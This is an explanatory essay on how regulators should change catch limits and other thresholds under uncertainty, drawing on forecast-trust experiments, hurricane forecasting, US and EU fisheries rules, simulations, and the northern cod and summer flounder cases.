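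Suppose a lake turns permanently murky once yearly phosphorus discharge exceeds some unknown level. If the discharge has been 100 for many years and the lake is still clear, the tipping point must be above 100. Cutting the discharge quickly to 60 would therefore not make this particular disaster less likely. But if the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, raising the discharge to 120 has a 20% chance of passing it. Raising it one unit at a time does not reduce that chance unless a warning sign appears before the tipping point.

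Fish stocks are more like the other kind of system. Suppose a stock stands at 200 units, shrinks by one for every unit-year of excess catch, and will collapse if it falls to some unknown size, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. The three-step phase-in allows 40 unit-years of excess catch, which reduces the stock to 160 and has a 20% chance of causing a collapse that an immediate cut would avoid. It is worthwhile only if its benefit over an immediate cut is more than a fifth of the harm from a collapse. The faster phase-in, with limits of 73 and 60, has about a 7% chance of causing such a collapse.

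Here, a long history of catching 100 units a year without a collapse does not show that this catch is still safe, because the stock is about to become smaller than it has ever been. Past safety is also weak evidence when damage takes years to appear, as with many causes of cancer. Before relying on a good record, managers should check that any damage would have appeared by now and that conditions have not changed.

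### Whether to loosen as quickly as to tighten

Being too strict usually does less harm than being too loose, so a delay in loosening should usually do less harm than a delay in tightening. For example, with the posterior of 85.6 ± 20, the best threshold is 60 if each unit by which the threshold exceeds the true safe level adds 9 to the yearly loss and each unit by which it falls short adds 1. The table shows how much the expected yearly loss rises at other thresholds.

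| Distance from 60 | Extra loss if the threshold is too high | Extra loss if the threshold is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 6 |
| 27 | 49 | 17 |
| 40 | 122 | 31 |

A small excess over the best threshold adds little expected loss, because the margin absorbs most of the excess. Over this range, the added loss grows at least as fast as the square of the excess, whereas it would grow in proportion to the excess if the safe level were known.

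Lowering the limit to 60 in three equal steps adds about 59 in losses, while raising it to 60 in three equal steps adds about 23. The same adjustment cost can therefore justify a slower pace for loosening than for tightening. But loosening seldom has large adjustment costs, because nobody has to catch the extra fish and boat owners who need time can take it.

The 10% quantile already reflects the concern that overfishing is worse than lost catch, so loosening slowly for that reason alone would count the same concern twice. The best reason to loosen slowly is that people may make commitments they cannot undo. If a higher catch limit leads owners to buy new boats and the next assessment reverses the increase, someone has to pay for the boats. Managers could reduce this cost by announcing that part of an increase is provisional. But if managers habitually loosen slowly, the industry has a reason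 to fight every tightening, because it expects to live with the result for years even if the evidence changes.

An agency can avoid frequent reversals by using a dead band, which means leaving the threshold alone unless the newly calculated value differs from it by more than a set amount. Suppose the right threshold is constant, but each year's calculation has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. An agency that followed every calculation would typically move the threshold by about 7 units a year for no reason. If it ignored differences of up to 10, it would make a needless change less than one year in 20, but the threshold could stay up to 10 units too loose, or more after an unlucky error. A band that allows tightening after a difference of 5 and loosening only after a difference of 10 reduces that risk, but makes needless tightening more common, with a chance of about 16% a year.

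When the difference exceeds the band, the agency should move all the way to the new value if the main cost of a change is the same whatever its size. If the cost depends on the size of the change, the agency should move only to the edge of the band. Before widening the band, it should try weighting old and new evidence better, which would remove much of the noise.

Stopping an activity can make it hard to find out when it would be safe to resume. A closed fishery no longer produces logbooks or landings for scientists to sample, so a cautious rule can keep it closed after the fish have recovered. Suppose the best estimate of a safe catch is 100, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. A rule that sets the catch at the 10% quantile would allow 68. If the stock varies by about 20% a year and nobody collects new data, the standard deviation will be 0.54 after five years. The same rule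 would then allow only 50, even though there is no evidence that the stock has declined.

Managers can avoid this by paying for surveys or allowing a small catch that scientists monitor closely. A monitored catch makes sense only if the stock can sustain it, and "scientific" catches can become an excuse for ordinary fishing. A fixed sampling plan and a published end date would make that misuse harder.

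### Whether reversals destroy trust

Officials may also worry that people will stop believing an agency that changes its mind. Burgeno and Joslyn tested a version of this idea in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*. Students at the University of Washington advised schools whether to close on a Wednesday, and were supposed to recommend closing if they expected at least six inches of snow. They saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, made their decision and then learned how much snow had fallen. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for keeping it open in heavy snow, and could earn money for the points they had left. They also rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

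Half of the main forecasts changed between Monday and Tuesday, and half of the Tuesday forecasts were wrong. The researchers ran three experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 363 | 162 | 158 |
| Loss of trust when the forecast changed | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Loss of trust when the forecast was wrong | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Trust in forecasts that changed and were right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
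| Trust in forecasts that stayed the same and were wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Changing a forecast reduced trust, but less than getting it wrong did. The last two rows compare a forecaster who updates with one who sticks to a mistake. The forecaster who updated was trusted more in each experiment, although the difference in the third was small enough to be due to chance. The third experiment is the most relevant to thresholds, because every change in its forecasts crossed the six-inch line, reversing what the student should do. People seem to mind a change more when it reverses a decision.

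The students responded sensibly to the changes in other ways. Their predictions followed Tuesday's forecast much more closely than Monday's. In the first experiment, they expected a wider range of outcomes after a change. In the second, they closed schools more often when Tuesday's forecast was only four inches but Monday's had been different. Their distrust of a forecaster who kept changing the forecast rarely grew over a series of trials.

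*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) repeated the task with 398 students and 130 pairs of forecasts based on a real storm. This time, larger changes slightly increased trust. Each extra inch of change cut the odds of a lower trust rating by 7 or 8%, while each inch of error raised them by about 15%. The positive effect may not hold elsewhere, because most of the changes raised the forecast and the snowfall usually turned out heavier still, so the changes looked justified. Also, fewer than a third of the changes crossed the six-inch line.

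*The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports that disagreement between two sources' forecasts for the same day did not significantly reduce students' trust. The students gave both sources equal weight.

These experiments are good evidence that people can cope with a changed estimate, but weaker evidence that they can cope with a changed rule. A student loses nothing when a snow forecast changes, but a skipper who sold a boat because of last year's catch limit has already lost out if that limit was wrong. The students also rated how much they trusted the forecast, not whether they thought the forecaster was honest or fair. Burgeno and Joslyn say that people may tolerate inconsistent advice less well than inconsistent forecasts, and mention a study linking conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina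 to people's failure to leave New Orleans.

The US National Hurricane Center has long assumed that big forecast changes are harmful. Its forecasters issue a new track for each storm every six hours, normally making only small changes to the previous one. Zelinsky and Pasch (2023) explain in *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction* that a large change followed by a return to the original forecast can damage credibility. They would rather recognise a change slightly late than keep reversing themselves. An earlier training talk, *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2011), gave the rule as "Don't Make Any Sudden Moves!", with an exception for when forecasters really have to.

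Both talks use Hurricane Dennis as an example. On 6 July the official forecast put landfall at the western end of Florida. Six hours later the computer models shifted towards New Orleans, but the forecasters moved their track only as far as Alabama. By the next morning most of the models had shifted back east, and the official track was close to the one Dennis took. If the forecasters had followed the models, they would have alarmed New Orleans and then had to reverse the forecast within a day.

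One well-chosen storm is weak evidence, and Berg and Brown's account of Hurricane Irene is more mixed. Over 12 hours in August 2011, the forecasters moved Irene's forecast track east three times in a row, twice stopping short of the average of the models. The forecast seems to have lagged behind the evidence. Two days later, the models jumped further offshore and then came back towards the official track, so holding steady was right that time.

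The Center's record suggests that smoothing need not make forecasts worse. In 2024 its Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than any individual model and changed less from one cycle to the next than the global models did, according to 10News' *National Hurricane Center says 2024 forecast tracks broke records for accuracy*. This is probably partly because the forecasters combine several models, which removes noise. *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues, 2024) still gives public confidence as the reason for continuity, but neither it nor the two training talks test whether continuity supports that confidence.

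An agency that revises a threshold only once a year should be more reluctant to make changes gradually. A hurricane forecaster who waits for one more update delays the change by six hours, but a fisheries manager who does so leaves the wrong limit in place for another season. Gradual change can also draw criticism. In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State kept a warning of destructive winds in place after the chance of an extreme storm had begun to fall. The winds never came, and critics across the country accused the forecasters of exaggerating.

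Repeated changes in the same direction, like Irene's over half a day, suggest that an agency is lagging behind its estimates and not just removing noise. Publishing the latest estimate alongside a smoothed threshold would let outsiders check for this, and stating the uncertainty may help preserve trust. In the 2023 snow experiment, students who also saw the probability of six inches or more trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions about closing schools.

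## Fisheries rules that limit how far a catch limit may move

Some fisheries managers decide how fast a catch limit may change before they know what the next assessment will show. They can adopt a phase-in rule or a change cap, which limits how far a catch limit may move in a single revision. With either one, managers don't have to argue over the pace of every cut, but they commit to a pace before they know how much harm a delay would do. The rules differ mainly in what happens when a stock is in trouble.

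### The US phase-in rule

Since October 2016, US federal guidelines have let regional councils phase in a change to the acceptable biological catch (ABC) over up to three years. The catch may not exceed the overfishing limit (OFL) in any of those years, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019). A council must state in its management plan when it will phase in changes and show by analysis that doing so prevents overfishing. It should also consider whether phase-ins suit stocks that are already overfished, since the main aim for those stocks is to rebuild them as quickly as possible.

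When the ABC is lowered in steps, each year's limit has to stay at or below the new OFL. Suppose a stock has an OFL of 1,000 tonnes and the council sets the ABC at 75% of the OFL, or 750 tonnes. If a reassessment lowers the OFL to 800 tonnes, the ABC should fall to 600. Three equal steps give limits of 700, 650 and 600 tonnes, all below the new OFL. But if the OFL falls to 600 tonnes, the ABC should fall to 450. The first of three equal steps would then be 650 tonnes, which is above the new OFL, so the council has to cut to 600 tonnes or less in the first year.

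The table repeats the second case, in which the OFL falls from 1,000 to 600 tonnes, for different margins.

| ABC as a share of the OFL | Old ABC (tonnes) | New ABC (tonnes) | First of three equal steps (tonnes) | Highest first-year limit under the phase-in (tonnes) | Share of the cut postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 940 | 564 | 815 | 600 | 10% |
| 88% | 880 | 528 | 763 | 600 | 20% |
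| 75% | 750 | 450 | 650 | 600 | 50% |
| 53% | 530 | 318 | 459 | 459 | 67% |

A council that keeps its ABC at 94% of the OFL, as the Pacific Council's σ of 0.5 implies for a P* of 45%, can postpone only a tenth of the cut. If b is the ABC as a share of the OFL, and the OFL stays at its new level, three equal steps fit only when the OFL has fallen by no more than

(1 − b) / (1 − b/3)

This is 33% when the acceptable biological catch is 75% of the overfishing limit, but only 9% when it is 94%. Fishing communities that press for a small gap between the two in ordinary years therefore give up most of the relief they could have had after a bad assessment.

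A catch limit that is being phased in can lead to overfishing even if it stays below the overfishing limit (OFL), because the OFL is only a best estimate. With an OFL of 600 tonnes and a σ of 0.36, the chance of overfishing would be 50% at a catch limit of 600 tonnes, 40% at 550 tonnes and 21% at 450 tonnes.

Conservation groups generally opposed the 2016 revision of the guidelines, and some commenters warned that phase-ins would make overfishing more likely, according to the Federal Register (2016). NOAA answered that councils must analyse every rule and show how it prevents overfishing. Phasing in a cut does add risk, but an analysis can at least show how much. *National Standard 1 Technical Guidance on Carry-over and Phase-in* (Holland, 2019) suggests that councils consider keeping a minimum gap between the ABC and the OFL throughout. In the example, a 10% gap would limit the first year's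 catch to 540 tonnes and the chance of overfishing to about 38%.

Holland also mentions that managers find it easier to keep catches within a limit that moves in small steps. By 2019, though, American phase-ins had been one-off cases, including bottomfish in the Western Pacific, pollock in the Gulf of Alaska, and an attempt for summer flounder that managers later abandoned.

### The European limit of 20% a year

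The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/472* (2019) sets out the plan for its western Atlantic waters. Scientists estimate a range of fishing rates around FMSY. Every rate in the range should yield at least 95% of the largest long-run catch and carry no more than a 5% chance of the spawning stock falling below Blim, the danger level. Ministers normally have to use FMSY or a lower rate. They may use a higher rate within the range to keep the change in catch limits between consecutive years to 20%, but only if the stock is above its trigger level. People often describe the plan as capping annual changes at 20%, but this provision only permits a higher fishing rate to keep changes within that limit.

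Southern hake, which Spanish and Portuguese boats catch around the Iberian peninsula, is a current example. The catch limit for 2026 is 17,445 tonnes, and ICES advised cutting it by 32% to 11,886 tonnes for 2027 (Faro de Vigo, *Los científicos apuestan por la cuota más baja de merluza*, 2026). In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a cut of only 20%, citing the plan's limit on annual variation (The Brussels Times, 2026). That would allow 13,956 tonnes (La Región, *Bruselas plantea recortar un 20% la cuota de merluza*, 2026). Ministers will negotiate the 2027 limit on 14 and 15 December (Europa Press, *Bruselas propone recortar un 20% la pesca de merluza sur*, 2026).

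The proposal would let boats catch 2,070 tonnes more than ICES advised. If ICES advised 11,886 tonnes again next year, a further cut of 15% would bring the catch limit down to that level in 2028.

As in the United States, the relief has to fit within a range that scientists have estimated. The proposed limit is 17% above the advice, and catch rises roughly in proportion to the fishing rate. So if the advice corresponds to FMSY, the top of the range has to be at least 17% above FMSY to permit this limit. If the top were 10% above FMSY, ministers could allow no more than about 13,100 tonnes, a cut of 25%.

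The permission no longer applies when a stock falls below its trigger level. Ministers must then act to rebuild the stock quickly, including by setting a fishing rate below the upper part of the range. If the stock is below Blim, they must go further and may suspend fishing that targets it. Whatever the state of the stock, the European Union regulation requires limits that keep its chance of falling below Blim under 5%. The 20% figure therefore does not legally protect a fleet that depends on a badly depleted stock.

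Two other proposals for 2027 confirm that larger or earlier cuts are possible. The Commission proposed cutting the catch limit for red seabream in Iberian waters by 35%, on precautionary grounds. For sole in the Bay of Biscay, it proposed a 15% cut instead of the 9% that fishing at the maximum sustainable rate would have meant, because the stock was low and might not recover even at that rate.

Withdrawing permission to soften cuts when a stock falls below a trigger level protects weak stocks, but it can also bring back the sudden cut that the permission was meant to avoid. Suppose ministers set the hake limit at 13,956 tonnes, the stock then falls below its trigger, and the next advice is 10,000 tonnes. The fleet would face a 28% cut, partly because a reduction was postponed the year before, and ministers would not be allowed to soften it.

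Caps can limit increases too. Blue whiting, a relative of cod that several countries share, has a 25% cap on increases. Its EU quota for 2027 was still undecided in early November because the scientific work was unfinished and the countries had not agreed on shares, La Región reported. A 25% increase exactly reverses a 20% cut, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the cap were 20% in both directions, a maximum cut followed by a maximum increase would leave the limit 4% lower than it started. A series of noisy assessments could then push the limit down even if the stock had not changed.

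### Southern bluefin tuna and exceptional circumstances

A management procedure goes further than a cap by specifying the data, the formula and the permitted changes in advance. The commission that manages southern bluefin tuna adopted one in 2011, after years of ordinary negotiations had failed to stop the stock's decline. The procedure was meant to give at least a 70% chance of rebuilding the spawning stock to 20% of its unfished size by 2035, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Case Studies of Harvest Strategies in Global Fisheries*.

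The formula set catch limits for three years at a time. It used an aerial survey of young tuna and the catch rates of longline boats, which reflect the number of older immature fish. Any change had to be at least 100 tonnes, to avoid trivial adjustments, and at most 3,000 tonnes, roughly 20% of the limit. Because the cap is fixed in tonnes, managers can make proportionally larger cuts when the limit is already low. A change of 3,000 tonnes is 15% of a 20,000-tonne limit but 30% of a 10,000-tonne one.

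Within about five years, the total weight of fish aged ten or more had risen from 5% to 9% of its unfished level, even though catch limits had gone up every year. Pew Charitable Trusts counts this as a considerable success. It is weak evidence for the formula, because all of those fish had hatched before the commission adopted it, so the formula could only have helped them survive.

The delay a cap causes depends heavily on its size. Suppose the right catch limit falls from 100 to 50 units and stays there, and managers cut as fast as the cap allows.

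| Largest cut allowed per year | Years in which the limit is still too high | Total excess catch, in years of the right catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 0.9 |
| 15% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 6 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 13 | 5.5 |

Reducing the cap from 20% to 5% makes the excess catch about six times as large. In practice the stock would probably shrink during the delay, so the right limit would fall further. Simulations that Kell and colleagues published in 2005 and 2006 fit this pattern. Caps of 20 to 40% hardly affected catches or stock size, but a 10% cap caused large changes in the stock and made it harder to meet management targets.

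A very tight cap on changes to a catch limit needs an escape clause. South Africa's hake procedure limited cuts to 5% a year, but lifted that limit if an index for either of the two hake species fell too low. Many procedures also have a written provision for exceptional circumstances, meaning situations outside the range that scientists tested. In those situations, managers can depart from the formula without abandoning the whole procedure.

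Deciding in advance what counts as exceptional makes it harder to invoke an exceptional-circumstances clause just because a cut is unwelcome. But the clause can still become routine. The procedure adopted in 2010 for Greenland halibut off eastern Canada limited annual changes in the catch limit to 5%, but from 2011 its exceptional-circumstances clause applied every year because two of the surveys gave extreme results. When this happens, either the surveys have become unreliable or scientists tested the formula on too narrow a range of conditions and need to revise it.

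Fishers may also accept a large change if they can see it coming. The rule for Pacific sardine off the US West Coast, as Pew Charitable Trusts describes it, was

catch limit = (estimated stock − 150,000 tonnes) × fraction × 0.87

The fraction was between 5% and 15%, depending on the sea temperature, and 0.87 was the share of the stock in US waters. With a fraction of 10%, a stock of 200,000 tonnes gave a limit of 4,350 tonnes, while a stock of 150,000 tonnes or less closed the fishery. According to Pew, the closure for the 2015–16 season surprised few people in the industry, and most supported it. Pew campaigns for such rules, so its account may be too favourable, but anyone with the stock estimate could have worked out the limit. A cap on changes to the limit would have allowed fishing to continue on a stock too small to support it.

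### What simulations show about stability and risk

Researchers compare these rules by simulating a fish stock and its assessments, then applying each rule over simulated decades. Since they know the true size of the simulated stock, they can count how often each rule leads to overfishing.

In a two-level model of North Sea plaice, a policymaker sets a quota each year to maximise long-run profits, while fishing companies decide how much to catch and whether to buy boats. The companies assume that the current stock and quota will last, so a good year leads them to buy boats that later stand idle. Across 5,000 simulated runs of 100 years each, capping the yearly change in quota at 15% or 30% hardly affected average profits. A 5% cap reduced idle capacity by 54% and long-run profits by only 1%.

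Caps cost more after a sudden loss of fish. With no cap, the policymaker closed the fishery for a year. Every cap between 5% and 30% prevented the closure and lowered profits over the following five years by 10 or 11%. With a cap, boats caught more fish in that period but spent more effort catching them, and the stock was further from its normal size at the end. But caps reduced idle capacity during the recovery by 38 to 50%.

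Mazur and colleagues tested four rules on simulated cod and haddock from 2019 to 2040: P*, a "ramp", a "step" and a ramp with a 20% cap. The ramp allowed a fishing rate of 75% of FMSY and lowered it steadily when the stock was below half its target. The step lowered the rate only from 75% to 70% of FMSY when the stock was depleted. The capped ramp also kept catches within 20% of the previous year's. No rule could set a catch above the estimated OFL, and stock assessments in the model normally took place every two years.

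The simulated cod stock started out depleted. The table shows how long it took to reach its target if the assessment was accurate, and at what point overfishing began if the assessment was wrong.

| Rule | Years to reach the target, accurate assessment | Start of overfishing if natural mortality had doubled unnoticed | Start of overfishing if warming had also reduced the number of young fish |
|---|---|---|---|
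| Ramp | 9 | By year 8 | After 6 years |
| P* | 9 | By year 6 | After 6 years |
| Step | 10 | Within 5 years | From the start |
| Ramp with a 20% cap | 9 | By year 15 | After 12 years |

The cap seems to have delayed overfishing by slowing increases in the catch limit. As the cod began to recover, the assessments overestimated the stock and the other rules raised catches too quickly. If the same error occurred while a stock was shrinking, a cap would instead contribute to overfishing by slowing the cuts.

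In the first few years of the simulation, while the cod was still depleted, the capped rule and the step rule had the highest fishing rates. When the only error was a failure to allow for warming, the capped rule caused some early overfishing, and the stock stayed depleted longer than under the ramp or P*. The good results later in the simulation therefore do not show that a cap is safe for a depleted stock that needs a large cut.

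The cap also made cod catches more variable in the long run, because a 20% change in a large catch is a lot of fish. For haddock, which occasionally produce a very large generation of young, the cap kept catches steady in the first five years but prevented boats from taking full advantage of the good years. The capped rule partly made up for this by leaving a larger stock and slightly higher catches after the first decade.

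Assessing the cod every year reduced overfishing in the long run, and under every rule the stock eventually rose out of its depleted state. More frequent assessments cost money, but they let managers make smaller changes to the limit without holding it above what the evidence supports.

In *Testing strategies for incorporating new information in fisheries management*, Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2025) simulated what happens after a mistaken assessment for two kinds of fish. They made the estimated overfishing limit (OFL) 25% too high or too low by giving the assessment wrong values for natural mortality, past catches and other quantities. In some runs the error lasted, while in others scientists corrected it after the first assessment. The stocks began at 48%, 34% or 28% of their unfished size. The four rules were P*, a phase-in, a limit on changes in the acceptable biological catch (ABC)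 and a limit on changes in the fishing rate, with a 15% constraint.

All four rules gave stable catches for the stocks that began at 48%. For the smaller stocks, catches under P* took several years to stabilize. The phase-in performed much like P*, with about the same total catch but more gradual changes. The limit on the ABC was the most cautious rule because it raised catches slowly. The limit on the fishing rate gave the most stability but increased the risk to depleted stocks, probably because managers could not lower the rate quickly enough.

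These tests support a cap of around 15 to 20% on changes to the catch limit for a healthy, regularly assessed stock, where delay does little harm. They give much less support for capping cuts when a stock is depleted. A rule could cap increases for every stock but cap cuts only for stocks above a trigger level. This would keep most of the stability and let managers act quickly when delay is most dangerous.

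### Errors that nobody simulated

A simulation can include only the errors that its designers thought of, and the range it tests for those errors may be too narrow. Privitera-Johnson and Punt's later simulations used an error of 25%, but with the σ of 0.45 that they had previously found for West Coast stocks, more than half of all OFL estimates would be wrong by more than that. A rule that copes well with a 25% error may still fail after a larger one.

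Some model assumptions rule out the worst outcomes. In the plaice model, boats stop fishing when fish become too scarce to pay for the trip, which always leaves enough fish for the stock to recover. The model can therefore show a cap delaying recovery but not causing a collapse. Mazur and colleagues assumed that fleets catch exactly the advised amount, whereas mackerel fleets have exceeded the advice for years. They also simulated each species separately, although boats in New England catch several together and may have to stop when they reach the limit for one.

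Scientists began designing the southern bluefin procedure in 2002 and had to start again about halfway through, after investigators found that fleets had been catching far more tuna than they reported. A formula that worked well in simulations based on the old catch figures might have failed in the real fishery, and running more of the same simulations would not have revealed the problem. The commission's 70% chance of rebuilding the stock by 2035 also depends on which errors the scientists chose to simulate. If they missed an important one, the true chance could be much lower.

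## Two fisheries where a needed cut was spread over years

Reassessments of northern cod off Newfoundland and summer flounder off the US Atlantic coast showed that the catch limits were far too high. In both fisheries, managers made only part of the needed cut at first. Canada closed its cod fishery three and a half years later. The American managers abandoned their phase-in after one year, and in 2019 they were able to raise the limit to nearly twice its 2018 level.

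### The 1987 assessment of northern cod

Fleets from a dozen countries drove the northern cod catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. The catch fell to 140,000 tonnes by 1978, the year after Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. The stock then grew, and companies borrowed heavily to build boats and processing plants. In 1982 a federal task force predicted a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987, according to Emery's *The Northern Cod Crisis* (1992).

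Scientists estimated the stock from research surveys and from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. The surveys always gave the lower estimate, and the scientists usually chose a figure about midway between the two. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991), admit that nothing justified that weighting. Trawler catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but part of the increase occurred because the fleet became more efficient.

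The 1986 survey found far more cod than the surveys of 1984 and 1985. The stock could not have grown that fast, so at least one of the surveys had to be wrong. The scientists suspected the two low ones because the water near the seabed had been unusually cold in those years. Those surveys had also found fewer flatfish of species that few boats were catching, which suggested that they had missed fish of all kinds. This explanation was correct, but it also made the 1986 figure easier to believe. Later analysis confirmed that the 1984 and 1985 figures were too low and showed that the 1986 figure was much too high.

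The 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes and implied a catch of about 290,000 tonnes for 1988, slightly above the limit of 266,000. By 1990, scientists thought the 1986 stock had been about 60% as large as the 1987 assessment indicated. The survey series went back only to 1978, so a single year's data could strongly influence the result.

Inshore fishermen had doubted the assessments for some time. Their catch had dropped from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986. In *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, a report by a government-appointed panel, Harris (1990) suggests that scientists might have taken this scepticism as a warning if they had been less committed to the idea that their policy was working.

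### From 266,000 tonnes to a closure

By early 1989, scientists had two more years of data and a less subjective way of fitting the model. The catch consistent with Canada's policy was now 125,000 tonnes, less than half the existing limit. In February the fisheries minister set the 1989 limit at 235,000 tonnes, a level meant to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size".

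| | Catch consistent with policy or advice (thousand tonnes) | Limit | Reported catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 293 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 125 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | none given | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 100–215 | 190 | 171 |
| 1992 | 185, then 50 | 120, then closed | 44 |

Most of these figures come from the Canadian fisheries department's *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic* (1993). The 1991 catch includes foreign catches estimated from Canadian patrols. Foreign boats fishing just outside Canadian waters pushed the 1989 catch over the limit.

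Harris's panel concluded that the fishing rate was at least 0.45, which would kill about 36% of the fishable stock in a year if no fish died of other causes. The target was about 0.2, or 18%. The panel wanted an immediate cut to 0.30 or less and a further cut to 0.20 as soon as feasible. It did not ask for 0.20 at once because it expected such a sudden cut to have drastic social and economic effects. The minister also favoured a gradual cut but disagreed with the panel about the pace, and in March 1990 refused to lower that year's limit again, citing the hardship it would cause.

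The slow pace in 1991 and early 1992 is harder to blame on the minister. The 1991 limit was within the range that scientists had advised, and the first limit for 1992, 185,000 tonnes, matched their advice. The 1990 survey had found an average number of cod. In February 1992 the minister lowered the limit to 120,000 tonnes. In June an international meeting of scientists concluded that a catch of about 50,000 tonnes would be consistent with the policy. Emery gives an estimate of 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes for the spawning stock, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. On 2 July the minister closed the fishery for two years. About 19,000 fishermen and plant workers qualified for emergency payments.

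### Whether Canada followed a "50% rule"

According to the fisheries department's 1993 report, managers of Atlantic groundfish introduced a "50% rule" in about 1987 to reach the target fishing rate gradually. As the name suggests, such a rule closes half the gap between the current rate and the target at each step. Stocks seemed large at the time, and nobody saw an urgent need for abrupt cuts. The rule did not work, according to the report, and fishing rates kept rising.

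The report marks the advice for cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence as following the rule in 1987 and 1988, but not the advice for northern cod. The 1989 limit for northern cod does not fit the rule either. Halving the gap between 0.45 and 0.2 would have meant a rate of about 0.32 and a catch of roughly 200,000 tonnes. The minister's limit of 235,000 tonnes implied a rate of about 0.4, which closed only about a fifth of the gap. One of the paths Harris modelled is close to a halving rule, with rates of 0.45, 0.32, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.20 in successive years. The minister seems to have chosen each limit separately, and the rate came down more slowly than it would have under the rule.

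### How much an immediate cut would have saved

From 1989 to 1991, boats caught about 268,000 tonnes more than they would have with a limit of 125,000 tonnes that everyone obeyed. How many of those fish would still have been alive in 1992 depends on how many would have died of other causes.

If about 18% of cod die of natural causes each year, as is usually assumed, some 190,000 tonnes of the extra catch would have survived to the start of 1992, ignoring growth. If natural deaths jumped to 55% in 1991, the figure would be about 110,000 tonnes. Even the lower figure is at least as much as the whole spawning stock that remained, although many of the extra fish would have been too young to spawn.

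There is good evidence that something besides fishing killed cod. The winters of 1991 and 1992 were among the worst on record for ice, and cod had been in poorer condition since 1990. Several species that boats hardly fished also declined. The autumn survey caught an average of 33 cod per tow in 1991 and only 9 in 1992, although the fishery had been closed since July. The department's report says that fishing had not increased enough to explain so many deaths.

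Those who blame overfishing can point to more than a decade of fishing at twice the intended rate. Boats also discarded fish and misreported catches, so they killed more fish than the records show. Cold water may have crowded the cod into smaller areas, so that fishing killed more of them. The department listed trawlers, foreign fleets, seals and the environment as possible causes and concluded that it could not rank them.

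An immediate cut would probably have left a much larger stock under either explanation, but it might not have prevented a closure. Colder water is a poor excuse for the delay, because if more cod were dying of natural causes, the safe catch was even lower than 125,000 tonnes.

### The reopening in 2024

Canada kept the commercial moratorium until 2024 and raised the catch limit again the following year. By then scientists had changed the assessment to take account of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website. They had also lowered the stock's danger level from about 790,000 tonnes of spawning fish. The 2026 estimate of spawning fish is about 540,000 tonnes, and the government classes the stock as healthy.

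Critics say that the definition of a healthy stock changed and the cod did not recover. They are right that the stock would still be in the danger zone by the old standard but, as with mackerel, a new estimate and an old danger level may not be comparable. The government could answer the criticism by publishing the old model's estimate from the latest data. If that estimate is also about 540,000 tonnes, the case for reopening depends almost entirely on the evidence for the new danger level. The overestimates of the 1980s are a good reason to keep a wide margin until several more surveys are in.

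### The phase-in for summer flounder

In 2015 an updated assessment of summer flounder called for a cut of about 45%. The regional council feared severe economic harm and asked its scientific committee to spread the cut over three years. The 2016 limit was 29% lower than the 2015 limit, according to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Summer Flounder Catch and Landings Limits* (2016).

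After that first step, the acceptable biological catch (ABC) would hardly fall. Managers expected the stock to grow until the limit was safe. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *2016-2018 Summer Flounder, Scup, and Black Sea Bass Specifications* (2015) acknowledges that the plan carried more risk than council policy allowed in 2016 and 2017, in exchange for less risk in 2018. The projected stock was the same size under the phase-in as under an immediate cut.

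The July 2016 update contradicted that forecast. The fishing rate had been 26% above the overfishing threshold in 2015, even though catches had mostly stayed within their limits. Six generations of young fish in a row had been less numerous than average. Earlier updates had again been too optimistic about the stock, continuing the retrospective pattern.

The table gives catches in millions of pounds (a million pounds is about 454 tonnes). The chances of overfishing follow from the committee's assumption that the overfishing limit (OFL) has a coefficient of variation of 60%.

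| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFL as forecast in 2015 | 18.06 | 19.82 | 22.40 |
| ABC under the phase-in | 16.26 | 15.86 | 15.68 |
| Chance of overfishing, as planned | 42% | 34% | 26% |
| OFL as forecast in 2016 | – | 16.76 | 18.69 |
| Chance of overfishing if the phase-in had continued | – | 46% | 38% |
| Revised ABC | – | 11.30 | 13.23 |
| Chance of overfishing with the revised ABC | – | 24% | 27% |

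If the council had kept to its plan, the risk in 2017 would have been higher than in 2016, and most of the promised reduction by 2018 would have disappeared. The scientific committee recommended dropping the phase-in. It argued that if the stock fell much further, the law would require a formal rebuilding plan, which would cost the industry more than the cut.

The ABC therefore fell by 30% in 2017. Only about a fifth of that drop, on a log scale, came from the lower OFL, and the rest came from restoring the margin that the phase-in had suspended. Fishing communities had been spared part of the cut for a year, then had to absorb it together with the reduction from the lower OFL.

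More than 1,200 people commented on the proposal, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2016). Many said flounder were plentiful. The Recreational Fisheries Alliance wanted to keep the ABC at 16.26 million pounds, only 3% below the new OFL for 2017. The government replied that a limit equal to the OFL would leave no allowance for scientific uncertainty.

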